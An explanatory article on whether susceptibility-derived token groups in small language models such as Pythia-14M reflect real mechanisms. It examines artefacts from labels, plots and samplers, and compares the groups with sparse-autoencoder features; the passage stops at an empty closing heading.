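# Validating susceptibility-derived token groups that have no known circuit

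## What is a susceptibility-derived token group?

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. Interpretability research studies how the network arrives at those probabilities. Susceptibility analysis, a recent interpretability method, measures how strongly each part of the network responds when a particular token becomes slightly more common in the data. A susceptibility-derived token group is a set of tokens that produce similar responses. Many of these groups look natural to a human reader, such as closing brackets, the last letters of words, and runs of spaces. One group, repeated sequences, matches a computation that researchers had already worked out by other methods. Most of the others have no such independent account, so it is unclear what they correspond to inside the network.

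### The vocabulary

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, short strings from a fixed list. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of one, a bracket or a newline. The method groups tokens in context, where a token in context, written xy, is a token y together with the text x before it. The model gives y a probability p(y|x), and the loss on y is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, its millions of numerical parameters, to lower the average loss.

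The networks are transformers, which process text in layers, each containing several attention heads. A head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and its weights determine which positions it draws from and what information it moves. A component is any chosen subset of the network's weights, here usually the weights of one attention head.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that interventions have shown to carry out a computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. After "the cat ... the", it raises the probability of "cat". One attention head records at each position which token came just before. A head in a later layer uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "the" and copies it.

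Researchers rely on two interventions to establish circuits. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average to see which predictions get worse. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, say one with an open round bracket and one with an open square bracket, and copies an internal activation (numbers the network computes on the way to its prediction) from the first run into the second. If the prediction then switches from "]" to ")", that activation carried the information about the bracket type. Both interventions change activations, whereas susceptibilities rest on small changes to the weights, as Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Structural Inference*, the paper that introduced them.

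### One susceptibility, worked by hand

Suppose y followed x slightly more often in the data than it does now. Training on the altered data would favour slightly different weights, and the susceptibility of a component C describes how C would respond to that shift. Retraining the network for every token would cost far too much, so Baker and colleagues work with a cloud of weight settings around the trained weights $w^*$. A setting is less probable in the cloud the more it raises the loss and the further it lies from $w^*$. For each setting $w$ they take $\phi_C(w)$, the rise in overall loss when only C's weights differ from their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the cloud's average of $\phi_C$ changes as y becomes more common after x, up to a constant factor. They prove that this rate equals minus a covariance over the original, unaltered cloud:

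$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on a single token and $L$ is the average loss over all tokens. The second quantity is therefore the token's relative loss, or how much worse than average the model does on that token at the setting $w$.

A simplified example uses four sampled weight settings and two tokens.

| Weight sample | Component's loss rise | Token A's relative loss | Token B's relative loss |
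|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means. For token A, the covariance is 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the susceptibility is −0.025. For token B, the covariance is −0.075 + 0.0625 = −0.0125, so the susceptibility is +0.0125.

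Making each token slightly more common gives results that agree with these numbers. If token A becomes more common by 0.1, each sample's share of the cloud changes by a factor of $e^{-0.1 \times \text{relative loss}}$. The average loss rise then falls from 0.25 to about 0.2475, a change of 0.1 × −0.025. The same increase for token B raises the average to about 0.25125.

Baker and colleagues call a negative susceptibility "expression". Settings that damage the component also make token A less probable, as one would expect if the component helps to predict A. They call a positive susceptibility "suppression", meaning that the component makes the token less probable, either directly or by favouring another continuation.

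"Suppression" covers both tokens that a component actively pushes down and tokens that it leaves alone. Token B is an example of the second kind. Its relative loss drops by 0.1 each time the overall loss rises by 0.1, so its own loss never changes. The component has no effect on B, but B's susceptibility is positive because the component helps the average token. Susceptibilities average to zero over the data, so the sign of a token's susceptibility is relative to the average token.

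The example also simplifies the sampling and the estimator. Baker and colleagues draw 100 weight settings from each of four chains using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes ordinary training steps with added random noise and, in this version, a pull back towards the trained weights. Their estimator combines two sets of samples, one in which only the component's weights vary and one in which all weights vary.

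Repeating the calculation for every component gives a susceptibility vector for each token in context, with one number per component. The vector depends on the context as well as the token. In a sample of scientific papers, Baker and colleagues found that the token "to" had both positive and negative susceptibilities for the same head. These clustered around two well-separated values, one for each of two kinds of context.

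### The labelled categories

The first groups came from labels that the researchers wrote themselves. A labelled category is a rule that a short program can apply to any text without consulting the model. Baker and colleagues used six: word start, word part, word end, induction pattern, spacing and right delimiter. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used eight, merging left and right delimiters and adding formatting and numeric tokens. These are the rules for the categories that mostly lack a known circuit:

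| Category | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiter | The token is on a fixed list of opening and closing brackets, including compounds | ")", "]", "}", ");" |
| Word end | The token consists only of letters, and a single formatting token, delimiter or space follows it in the text | "inate" in el·im·inate, before a space |
| Word part | The token consists only of letters and is not a word end in its context | "im" in el·im·inate |
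| Spacing | The token consists only of spaces, newlines, tabs, carriage returns or form feeds | a space, a newline, two newlines |
| Formatting | The token is on a fixed list of marks that structure a document beyond simple spacing | ".", "," |

A word start is a space followed by letters within one token. An induction pattern is a repeated pair of tokens, uv ... uv, where v follows u at most 5% of the time in general and neither u nor v is on a short list of very common tokens.

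The category names can mislead. "Formatting" includes ordinary punctuation. The word-end category includes whole words as well as endings, because the small model's tokenizer often gives a space its own token, so "the" appears as letters followed by a space. Wang and colleagues find "the", "and" and "to" among the word ends, along with endings such as "ical" and "ify". Similarly, the first piece of a word counts as a word part if it has no leading space, like "wa" in wa·vel·ength.

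A more serious oddity is that whether y counts as a word part or a word end depends on the token after it. The model computes its probability for y from x alone, so that probability can't depend directly on whether y ends its word. If the two categories have different susceptibility vectors, the difference must come from information already in x and y, for example, that "ical" usually ends a word and "wa" usually does not.

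Delimiters, formatting tokens, word starts and word parts do not overlap, but other pairs of categories can. For example, the last piece of a repeated word is a word end and may also complete an induction pattern. The tokens in a category can also differ between tokenizers. The Pythia models discussed below have single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, while the small model's tokenizer typically splits a run of spaces into separate tokens.

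### Three ways of making groups

Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, but without the MLP sublayers that full-size transformers also have. It was trained on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of varied text, with a vocabulary limited to 5,000 tokens. They sampled 20,000 tokens in context from each of a range of sources, such as code, patents and legal opinions, and arranged the susceptibilities in a matrix for each layer, with a row per token in context and a column per head. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the axis along which the rows vary most, then the perpendicular axis along which they vary most, and so on.

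The first axis accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. It separates tokens that nearly all heads suppress (broadly word ends, induction patterns and right delimiters) from tokens that nearly all heads express (broadly word starts and spaces). The second axis accounted for 1.83% and 0.39%. It separates word ends from induction patterns, and its weights on the heads identify the heads in the known induction circuit. The third axis accounted for 0.73% and 0.11%, and has right delimiters at its negative end.

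PCA produces axes, which have no boundaries to separate tokens into groups. Researchers bring in the categories only afterwards, when they take the tokens with the most extreme positions on an axis and count how many carry each label. In a repetition of the analysis by Wang and colleagues, word starts made up 30.2% of the most extreme 1% of tokens at the negative end of the first axis, so about 70% of those tokens fell outside the category that is supposed to be most prominent there.

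Wang and colleagues plotted 260,000 tokens in context for the same small model. They represented each token by its 16 susceptibilities, rescaled each susceptibility to the same mean and spread, and applied UMAP, an algorithm that lays out high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close. They coloured each point by its token's category. The cloud is long and thin because the first axis dominates, and the colours form bands along it. Word ends run down one side, induction patterns run down the other, and delimiters gather near one end. Spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens stick out from the body in what Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin.

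UMAP had no access to the labels, so the agreement between colour and position is a real finding about the vectors. However, the rules determine the groups' names and boundaries, and the fin's outline was judged by eye. The same paper computes a per-pattern susceptibility, which is the average vector over all tokens in a category. Such an average exists for any set of tokens, even if they have nothing in common.

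The third procedure starts without labels. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-weight model from a public family of language models trained on the Pile. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and computed a vector of 32 susceptibilities for each token. They then clustered these vectors.

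1. They rescale each column to mean zero and unit spread, then shift each row to mean zero. The second operation removes the tendency of all components to respond alike, which would otherwise swamp every distance.
2. They link each point to its 45 nearest neighbours. A link is stronger the closer the two points are, relative to how crowded their surroundings are.
3. They pick a random point that the procedure has not yet dealt with and rank the points around it by personalised PageRank: how often a random walk along the links visits each point if at every step it has a 0.1% chance of jumping back to the start. With their settings about 10,000 points get a rank.
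4. They go down the ranking and cut it where the set above the cut has the lowest conductance. Conductance is the share of a set's links, by weight, that lead outside it. A value near 0 means a well-separated set, and a random set scores about 1.
5. If the best set takes in more than 99% of the ranked points, the walk has started in the dense main body, and they discard all those points as later starting places. If it has fewer than 20 points, they discard only the start. Otherwise they record the set as a cluster and retire its members.
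6. They stop when less than 0.1% of the points remain.

The procedure produced 510 clusters. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then wrote a description of each cluster, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the descriptions by hand. The clusters range in size from 60 tokens in context, for dashes used as separators, to 7,071, for prepositions. The mean is 976, so the clusters together hold roughly 498,000 of the 780,000 points, and more than a third of the sample belongs to no cluster. Gordon and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML.

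The clusters are often finer than any of the labels. An opening parenthesis after a function name, as in f(x), falls in a different cluster from one before an option in a multiple-choice question. The slash has separate clusters for division, for dates, and for web addresses or file paths. The asterisk used for multiplication is in a different cluster from the asterisk that marks italics. Other clusters join different tokens that do the same job, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues coloured their own plots by ten categories, the earlier eight plus function words and capitalised words, and found that a cluster tends to lie within one colour.

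If "delimiter" breaks up into a dozen clusters with different vectors, a search for a single mechanism behind delimiters may start from a unit that the model does not have. A labelled category can fail this way because its author chose it before anyone looked at the network. A cluster, by contrast, is defined only for one model, one sample of text and one set of parameters, such as the 45 neighbours and the 20-point minimum, and its name is a later guess at what its members share.

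### Why similar vectors might mean something

Gordon and colleagues offer a theory of why clusters form. It starts from a table of the true next-token probabilities, with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, writes this table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern, called a mode, links a kind of context to a kind of next token.

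Their toy case has three contexts, all ending in a full stop. The first is always followed by a capitalised word, the second always by a newline, and the third by either. The decomposition gives two modes, a weighted average of the two continuations and the contrast between them. The third context has exactly zero weight in the contrast mode, whatever the probabilities of its two continuations.

They then prove that a susceptibility vector is a weighted sum over modes:

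$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{\chi}$$

The weight $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how much the pairing of context pattern α with continuation pattern β accounts for y following x, and depends only on the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the response of the model's components to that pairing. The last term is a constant that makes the average zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they get similar vectors.

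The paper states explicitly that the converse does not hold. Two tokens' vectors can be close because the tokens share a reason, but they will also be close if the tokens differ only in a mode to which the model has developed no response. Nobody can check directly which modes lie behind a cluster, since that would take the full table of true probabilities for natural text. For real language, the claim that each cluster reflects one dominant mode is therefore a hypothesis.

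### What "validated" could mean

Validating a group can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may provide little support for another.

Validating a group can mean showing that it is stable, so that a fresh sample, another training run, different sampler settings or a different model would produce it again. Gordon and colleagues argue for this kind of stability by showing that the Pythia-14M clusters still hold together in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and by reporting that plain Gaussian noise in place of their sampler gives fewer and poorer clusters. Stability rules out accidents, but it is weak evidence about computation. The weights $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ are properties of the data, and two models trained on the same text could group tokens alike while predicting them by different means.

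It can also mean that the model represents the group, so that something in its activations distinguishes the group's tokens from the rest. The usual tool for finding such a difference is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions in the activations, each active on few inputs. A direction that is active only on the group's tokens is evidence that the model represents the group. Gordon and colleagues use the word "validating" for comparing groups with autoencoder directions in this way. But a network can carry information that does not affect the prediction under study, and finding the direction does not show whether or how later layers use it.

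In the most demanding sense, a token group is a set of tokens predicted by one mechanism. The same components, connected in the same way, would have to raise the probability of each token, and ablating or patching those components would have to change these predictions together while leaving unrelated predictions mostly unchanged. Induction patterns come closest to meeting this standard, because ablation studies had identified induction heads before anyone computed a susceptibility.

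For the other groups, mechanisms are currently inferred from geometry. The two uses of the opening parenthesis land in different clusters, which Gordon and colleagues take to suggest that they "involve different computational mechanisms". The different vectors show that the components' losses vary with the two uses in different ways, but the cause could be two separate computations or one computation that receives different contexts. Two distinct computations could also fall in the same cluster, because each vector summarises the whole network in 32 numbers, and computations that pass through the same heads could produce nearly the same vector.

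## Could the groups be artefacts of the labels, the plot or the sampler?

Searching for the mechanism behind a group only makes sense if the group reflects something in the network's computation. The group could instead be an artefact of the labels, the plot or the sampler. The labels are rules about strings, the plotting algorithm distorts distances, and every susceptibility depends on a sampler whose settings the researchers chose.

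### Token identity

The delimiter, spacing and formatting labels depend on the string of the token y itself, so a plot in which delimiters gather at one end may show only that brackets resemble other brackets. To score a candidate next token, a transformer compares its final activations with a fixed list of numbers for that token, called the token's output vector. Every ")" has the same output vector, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar ones. When the sampler perturbs the weights, the losses on closing brackets will therefore tend to rise and fall together, and their susceptibilities will be similar whatever computation led to each prediction. The same explanation could apply to word ends, since their label depends on a token after y that the model has not seen.

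The training history of the small model counts against the simplest form of this worry. Wang and colleagues drew the same plot at several points in training, which ran for roughly 50,000 steps. The colours are mixed along the body at step 900, most of it still looks scrambled at step 9,000, and the bands are clear by step 17,500. The labelling rules stayed the same throughout, so the bands depend on something the model learned. That could still be token identity, because a model has to learn its output vectors too.

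A better test holds the token fixed and varies its use. The asterisk and the opening parenthesis, whose uses fall into different clusters in Pythia-14M, are two such cases, and Gordon and colleagues find many more:

| Token | One use | Another use, in a different cluster |
|---|---|---|
| `.` | decimal point | end of a statement |
| `$` | start of a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language | end of a formula |
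| `00` | minutes in a time, as in 12:00 | a byte in code, after "0x" |
| `"` | opening a quotation | closing a quotation |

Token identity can't produce these splits, because the string is the same on both sides. It also doesn't explain clusters that join different strings, such as one of the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign, and another of the exponents 4 to 7. A cluster of closing quotation marks includes tokens that combine the mark with a comma or full stop, while quotation marks in code are mostly in other clusters.

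A weaker version of the confound remains, though. A rule that used the previous token could reproduce several of the splits. For example, "00" follows "0x" in one case and a colon in the other, and the variables and exponents both follow a fixed operator. The kind of document may also matter. The clusters for variables, exponents and function-call brackets all come largely from one of the sample's 13 sources, a set of program-generated maths questions in highly repetitive formats.

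Under their theory, this is not a flaw. The simplest mode is a pair of tokens that only occur together, and their list includes clusters such as "lot" in "a lot" and "on" in "based on". But if a two-token rule can reproduce a group, there is little reason to expect a dedicated mechanism for it. The grammatical clusters are better evidence of one. For example, one cluster contains "to", "on", "by" and "in" after passive verbs and similar phrases, so both the token and the word before it vary.

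Much of the grouping seems to come from the identity of the next token, with context dividing the tokens further. Gordon and colleagues report an average token entropy of 1.23 per cluster, where entropy measures how varied the next tokens are. This is equivalent to an even spread over two to four tokens, depending on the base of the logarithm. In seven of the twelve groups they mark on their main plot, every member has the same next token. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and judged that, in most of them, one theme describes more than 90% of the members. The random choice rules out cherry-picking, but a cluster made up of one token would also pass this test.

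### The small remainder

In the small model, the first principal component, the response shared by all heads, accounts for almost all of the variance. It does not simply measure how hard the token is to predict, since Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities correlate very weakly with both token loss and ablation effects. Any other differences between groups lie in the remaining variance, which is 4.66% in the first layer (layer 0) and 0.86% in the second (layer 1).

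A component can carry signal even if it explains little of the variance. The second component explains 0.39% of the variance in layer 1, yet it picks out the known induction circuit in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. This is strong support for that component, but the groups without a known circuit depend on weaker ones, down to 0.11% in layer 1 for the component associated with right delimiters. For the spacing fin, Wang and colleagues analysed both layers together and concluded that the separating information lies somewhere in the fourth and later components, which together explain 1.61% of the variance.

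The clustering of Pythia-14M handles the shared response by shifting each token's vector to mean zero. Take three tokens, P, Q and R, and three heads:

| Token | Original vector | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| P | (−1.0, −1.1, −0.9) | (0, −0.1, 0.1) |
| Q | (−2.0, −2.1, −1.9) | (0, −0.1, 0.1) |
| R | (−1.0, −0.9, −1.1) | (0, 0.1, −0.1) |

Before centring, P is about six times closer to R than to Q, but afterwards P and Q coincide. The procedure now groups tokens by which heads respond more than the others and ignores how strongly the heads respond overall. This helps when looking for specialised parts of the network, but in this example it means that differences of a tenth determine the grouping, and sampling errors of that size would too. The problem is milder in Pythia-14M than in the small model, because the first component accounts for 71% of the variance in Pythia-14M, which leaves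 more for the other components.

### The plot

UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points close, but it doesn't preserve large distances, and it tends to even out differences in density. If the number of neighbours is set too low, the plot can show clusters that aren't in the data.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the plot created the group of spacing tokens. At step 9,000, a clump of these tokens, the fin, separates from the main body of the plot whether it is drawn with 45 neighbours or 125. They also varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every version. A plot of the first three principal components does not support the separation, because the fin's tokens sit in a dense patch in the middle of the head. The average susceptibilities of spacing tokens also change with the number of spacing tokens before them,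 and this evidence does not depend on any plot.

Gordon and colleagues found the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M by clustering the full 32-number vectors. They used UMAP only for illustration, so it can't have created the clusters. They say that their results are robust to reasonable changes in the clustering settings, although the boundaries between clusters could move.

### Replacing the sampler with noise

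The sampler is the part of the method most specific to susceptibilities. It is supposed to draw weight settings $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left\{-n\beta\, L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on a sample of data. The number $n\beta$ determines how strongly a rise in loss counts against a setting, and $\gamma$ determines how strongly distance from the trained weights does. For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues used $n\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 300$.

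If $n\beta$ is zero, the loss drops out and the sampler draws plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The rest of the calculation stays the same, including the covariance with each token's loss. If the clusters came out equally well, the claim that they reflect the shape of the loss around the trained weights would be in trouble. Gordon and colleagues ran this baseline on the same tokens:

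| | Usual sampler | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Mean cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Share of all tokens in a cluster (calculated) | 64% | 21% |
| Average token entropy | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance on the first component | 71% | 87% |

The last row helps explain the others, because the heads' susceptibilities are much more alike under Gaussian noise, which leaves less to tell tokens apart by. The noise baseline also loses distinctions that matter to a reader, such as the one between opening and closing quotation marks. In web-page code, the usual sampler gives clusters for the "<" that opens a tag and for the "</" that begins a closing tag, but the baseline gives one cluster for "</" and none for "<".

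The loss term clearly contributes something, but noise alone still yields 288 clusters, more than half of the original 510. These clusters have lower entropy, so they are closer to single-token groups, as one would expect if similar output vectors were enough to form a cluster. Some of the original clusters may therefore depend little on the sampler or the theory behind it.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear measure of cluster quality. Bigger and more varied clusters aren't necessarily better, since lumping unrelated tokens together would also make a cluster bigger and more varied. This makes the quotation marks more convincing than the totals, because a reader can tell opening from closing marks without using a model. The baseline also doesn't test whether the sampler draws from the intended distribution. A biased sampler could easily beat pure noise, and Baker and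 colleagues name the poorly understood effect of the sampler's settings as a main limitation of their method.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

The strongest objection to the sampler comes from work on a related quantity, the local learning coefficient, which roughly counts how many directions in weight space the data constrain. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) estimates this coefficient for Pythia-1B on strings of nested brackets. Researchers usually estimate it with SGLD, the same family of sampler used to estimate susceptibilities.

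Ji and colleagues defined limits within which a sample counts as near the trained model. Its next-token probabilities may shift by at most 0.02 nats (the unit of the loss) on a standard distance between probability distributions. Its loss may shift by at most 0.1 and its accuracy by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix may move by more than half the typical size of its weights. They then ran two chains in each of 24 conditions, covering five components and the whole model at four points in training.

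With the standard software's settings ($\gamma = 100$), no chain ended inside this region. The median chain had moved the weights by 2.96 times their typical size at the smaller of two step sizes and by 6.88 times at the larger. The median shift in the probabilities was at least 1.56 nats, nearly 80 times the limit. The sampler could also improve the model on its small batch of data, so the loss fell below its starting value and most of the estimated learning coefficients were negative, which is impossible for a count of directions.

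Increasing $\gamma$ doesn't solve the problem. To hold the weights within a twentieth of their typical size, Ji and colleagues needed a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss has a negligible influence on the samples, which are then just Gaussian noise in a very small ball.

Gordon and colleagues' baseline suggests that susceptibilities need samples shaped by the loss to produce good clusters. In Pythia-1B, the loss hardly shapes samples that are close enough to the original model to preserve its predictions. If the same were true of Pythia-14M, the better clusters would come from samples in which the model no longer makes its usual predictions.

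The identity between a susceptibility and a covariance holds even if the sampler draws from a wide cloud of weight settings. But if those settings damage the network, the susceptibility describes how the damaged versions respond to a change in the data, and a mechanism inferred from it might not be the one the intact network uses.

There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this objection to the Pythia clusters. Ji and colleagues did not compute susceptibilities. A learning coefficient depends on the absolute size of the loss rise, whereas a susceptibility measures how one token's loss and a component's loss vary together, which could remain informative further from the trained weights. Ji and colleagues ran their chains for 160 steps, while Gordon and colleagues ran theirs for about 5,500, which gives the chains more time to settle. The sampler for the Pythia clusters also rescales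 its steps separately for each weight, which the sampler used by Ji and colleagues did not, and the clusters come from varied text in a model roughly 70 times smaller.

The published settings could still let the sampler move far from the trained model. On its own, a pull of $\gamma = 300$ allows each weight a typical displacement of $1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.058. Ji and colleagues' figures imply a typical weight of about 0.024 in Pythia-1B, so this displacement would be more than twice as large. This is only a rough guide for Pythia-14M, because the loss term restrains movement in directions where the loss rises steeply and smaller models may have larger weights. It applies more directly to the 1.4-billion-weight model, for which Gordon and colleagues also used $\gamma = 300$. To check whether this affected the groups, one could measure how far the chains behind the 510 clusters moved the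 weights and predictions, then repeat the clustering with only the draws that stayed close to the trained model.

### Other training runs and larger models

Artefacts of one training run should disappear on retraining. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis on three more copies of the small model, with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The overall layout was much the same, including the bands of colour and the spacing fin, even though different heads perform the same function in different copies. For example, heads 6 and 7 of the second layer perform induction in one copy, and heads 1 and 3 do so in another.

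In only two of the four copies, a clump of spacing tokens breaks away from the main body as the fin develops and later rejoins it. Wang and colleagues don't know why, and they studied the other copies less closely than the original. It is therefore unclear whether the same kind of mechanism produces the fin in all four.

Gordon and colleagues took the 510 sets of tokens they found in Pythia-14M and measured their conductance in five larger models, which have 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. They computed the links between tokens from each larger model's own susceptibilities. In all five models, the conductance was well below 1, the score of a random set, so the tokens in these sets are still more closely linked to each other than those in a random set, even in models that weren't used to define the sets.

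Random sets are a weak baseline, though. A random set mixes brackets, verbs and runs of spaces, while the members of any set of closing brackets share an output vector, which tends to lower the set's conductance. A fairer comparison would use sets with the same next tokens as the cluster but from other contexts. If the real clusters still had clearly lower conductance, the larger models would be reproducing the division by context as well as by string.

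Clustering the larger models from scratch produced 358 clusters in the 31-million-weight model and between 241 and 311 in the other four, compared with 510 in the smallest, Pythia-14M. Most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder as models grow, that distances become noisier with more components, and that larger models may respond to more modes at once. The first two explanations would make the decline a measurement problem, while the third would mean that the clusters become less distinct with scale.

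All of these models learned from the same collection of text, and the Pythia models share a tokenizer, so the agreement between them could come from the text alone.

Of the three meanings of validation, the controls mainly support stability, and they support it better for the broad layout than for any particular cluster. They also provide weak evidence about representation, because a model whose losses on opening and closing quotation marks respond differently must carry some information about which is which. None of the controls locates that information in the activations or intervenes on the computation, so whether a single mechanism predicts a group's tokens remains open.

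## Do sparse-autoencoder features confirm the groups?

Gordon and colleagues also compared their 510 clusters with sparse-autoencoder features and found a counterpart for about half. Two very different methods therefore pick up some of the same patterns. However, the researchers looked for the features at a position where the features could not have helped the model predict the cluster's tokens.

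### What an autoencoder provides

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In Pythia-70M the list has 512 numbers. The network seems to store far more than 512 patterns there by letting them overlap, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping patterns. It converts the list $a$ into a much longer list $z$, here with 32,768 entries, and then rebuilds $a$ from $z$:

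$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training chooses the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that the rebuilt list $\hat{a}$ stays close to $a$ while only a few entries of $z$ are above zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction in the activations. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is active. One feature might respond to closing tags in web pages and another to the word "and".

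### The comparison, step by step

Gordon and colleagues had no autoencoders for Pythia-14M, so they used ones that another group had trained on layers 2, 3 and 4 of the larger Pythia-70M, with 98,304 features in total.

Their cluster 95 consists of opening parentheses after function names in algebra problems. For 30 of its contexts, they ran Pythia-70M on a 60-token window around the parenthesis and computed every feature's activation at every position. A feature counted as active on the parenthesis if its activation there was at least 0.1 and also reached the 90th percentile of its own activations in the window, meaning the parenthesis had to be among roughly the six positions where the feature was most active.

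They then ranked the features by their average activation on the 30 parentheses and chose the highest-ranked one that was active in at least 80% of the contexts (24 of 30). For cluster 95 this was feature 834 of layer 3, which was active in 93.3% of them (28 of 30). To check whether the feature was active everywhere, they also measured it on up to 30 contexts from each of 20 other clusters drawn at random. It was active in 4.3% of these (26 of 600).

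Cluster 250 contains the answers "True" and "False" in maths problems. Its matching feature, from layer 4, was active in 90% of the cluster's contexts and 0.2% of other contexts.

Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and almost all the baselines were below 5%. Gordon and colleagues caution that the comparison "validates cross-method consistency but does not establish a one-to-one correspondence". Several features are normally active on any one token, whereas their procedure puts each token in context into at most one cluster, so a token that fits several overlapping patterns may have a feature for one pattern and a cluster for another.

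### What a match shows

Luck can't explain the matches. Suppose that a feature is active on 5% of tokens and has nothing to do with a given cluster. If the 30 contexts were independent, its probability of reaching 24 would be about

$$\binom{30}{24} \times 0.05^{24} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 3 \times 10^{-26}$$

With 98,304 features to choose from, the probability that any of them would reach 24 is still only about $3 \times 10^{-21}$.

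But the contexts in a cluster are not independent, because the clustering grouped them together. In many clusters they all end in the same token, so a feature that responds to that token, however it is used, will be active on nearly all of them.

The baseline does little to catch such token detectors. Suppose a feature is active on every opening parenthesis and nothing else. At least eight of the 510 clusters consist mainly of opening parentheses, and the feature would match all eight. When one of them is tested, the other seven make up only about 1.4% of the clusters from which the baseline is drawn, so the expected baseline would be about 1.4%. That would look like excellent specificity, although the feature would be active on parentheses in both function calls and multiple-choice options. Feature 834's 4.3% baseline could arise this way, because one other parenthesis cluster among the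 20 could account for all 26 activations. It could also come from scattered activations on unrelated tokens, and the published figures don't distinguish the two.

The full list of matches contains many features that match more than one cluster:

| Feature | Clusters that it matches |
|---|---|
| Layer 2, no. 1172 | Four clusters of the word "and" |
| Layer 3, no. 834 | Two clusters of "(" after function names |
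| Layer 3, no. 1074 | "Let" at the start of a maths problem; the variable v after "Let"; "usepackage" in LaTeX; the D of "DSP16" in code; the slash after "HOU" in Enron email addresses |
| Layer 4, no. 6666 | "are" after "minutes"; ")?" at the end of a maths question; the journal code "pone"; "00" in citation numbers |

The feature for "and" confirms that Pythia-70M represents the word, but does not support dividing "and" into four clusters. The cluster descriptions do not explain why each of the last two features is active on all of its clusters, so these features must be responding to something the descriptions leave out. The baseline misses these cases too, because a feature active on four or five of the 510 clusters would have a baseline of about 1%.

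Some of the matches do separate uses of the same token. Opening parentheses after function names match feature 834, while both clusters of opening parentheses before multiple-choice options match feature 31725 in the same layer. This is stronger evidence that the model represents the use as well as the token. It would be stronger still if Gordon and colleagues had measured each feature on the other feature's clusters.

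Matches are also more common among the simplest clusters, those that a two-token rule could reproduce. Roughly 85% of the clusters that Gordon and colleagues class as bigrams, such as "on" in "based on", have a match. They describe 18 clusters as relatively abstract, because these either join different tokens with the same role or can only be recognised from structure over a longer stretch of text, but only three of the 18 have a match. One of these three, the double space between multiple-choice options, shares its feature with "type" in "ref-type".

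### The wrong position and another model

A transformer computes its probability for a token at the position before that token. In f(x), it predicts the opening parenthesis while processing f. Gordon and colleagues read the features one position later, at the parenthesis. By then the model has received the parenthesis as input, so distinguishing it from other tokens takes no computation. The features at that position can affect only the predictions of later tokens, such as x.

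The susceptibility of the parenthesis concerns the earlier step, at f, where the model predicts the next token. A relevant feature would be active on f and mean something like "function name, parenthesis likely next". Such a feature may exist, but the comparison did not look for it. A match therefore shows only that the model distinguishes the group's tokens after reading them, though it may well distinguish them beforehand too.

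Comparing Pythia-14M clusters with autoencoder features from Pythia-70M adds a step to the inference. Gordon and colleagues justify this by noting that the clusters remain coherent in larger models, and they also list it as a limitation. They could check directly with existing data, since they also computed susceptibilities for Pythia-70M and found 254 clusters, which they could compare with autoencoders from the same model.

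Gordon and colleagues also point to a resemblance that doesn't depend on the matching rule. In web-page code, separate clusters cover the successive parts of a tag: the opening angle bracket, the tag name, attributes such as "class", and the closing tag. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a very similar network among the autoencoder features of a one-layer transformer. The two agree on a whole sequence of roles, which a detector for one token can't reproduce. But the comparison is qualitative, and web pages have such a rigid format that any method would tend to find the same parts.

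### Clusters without a match

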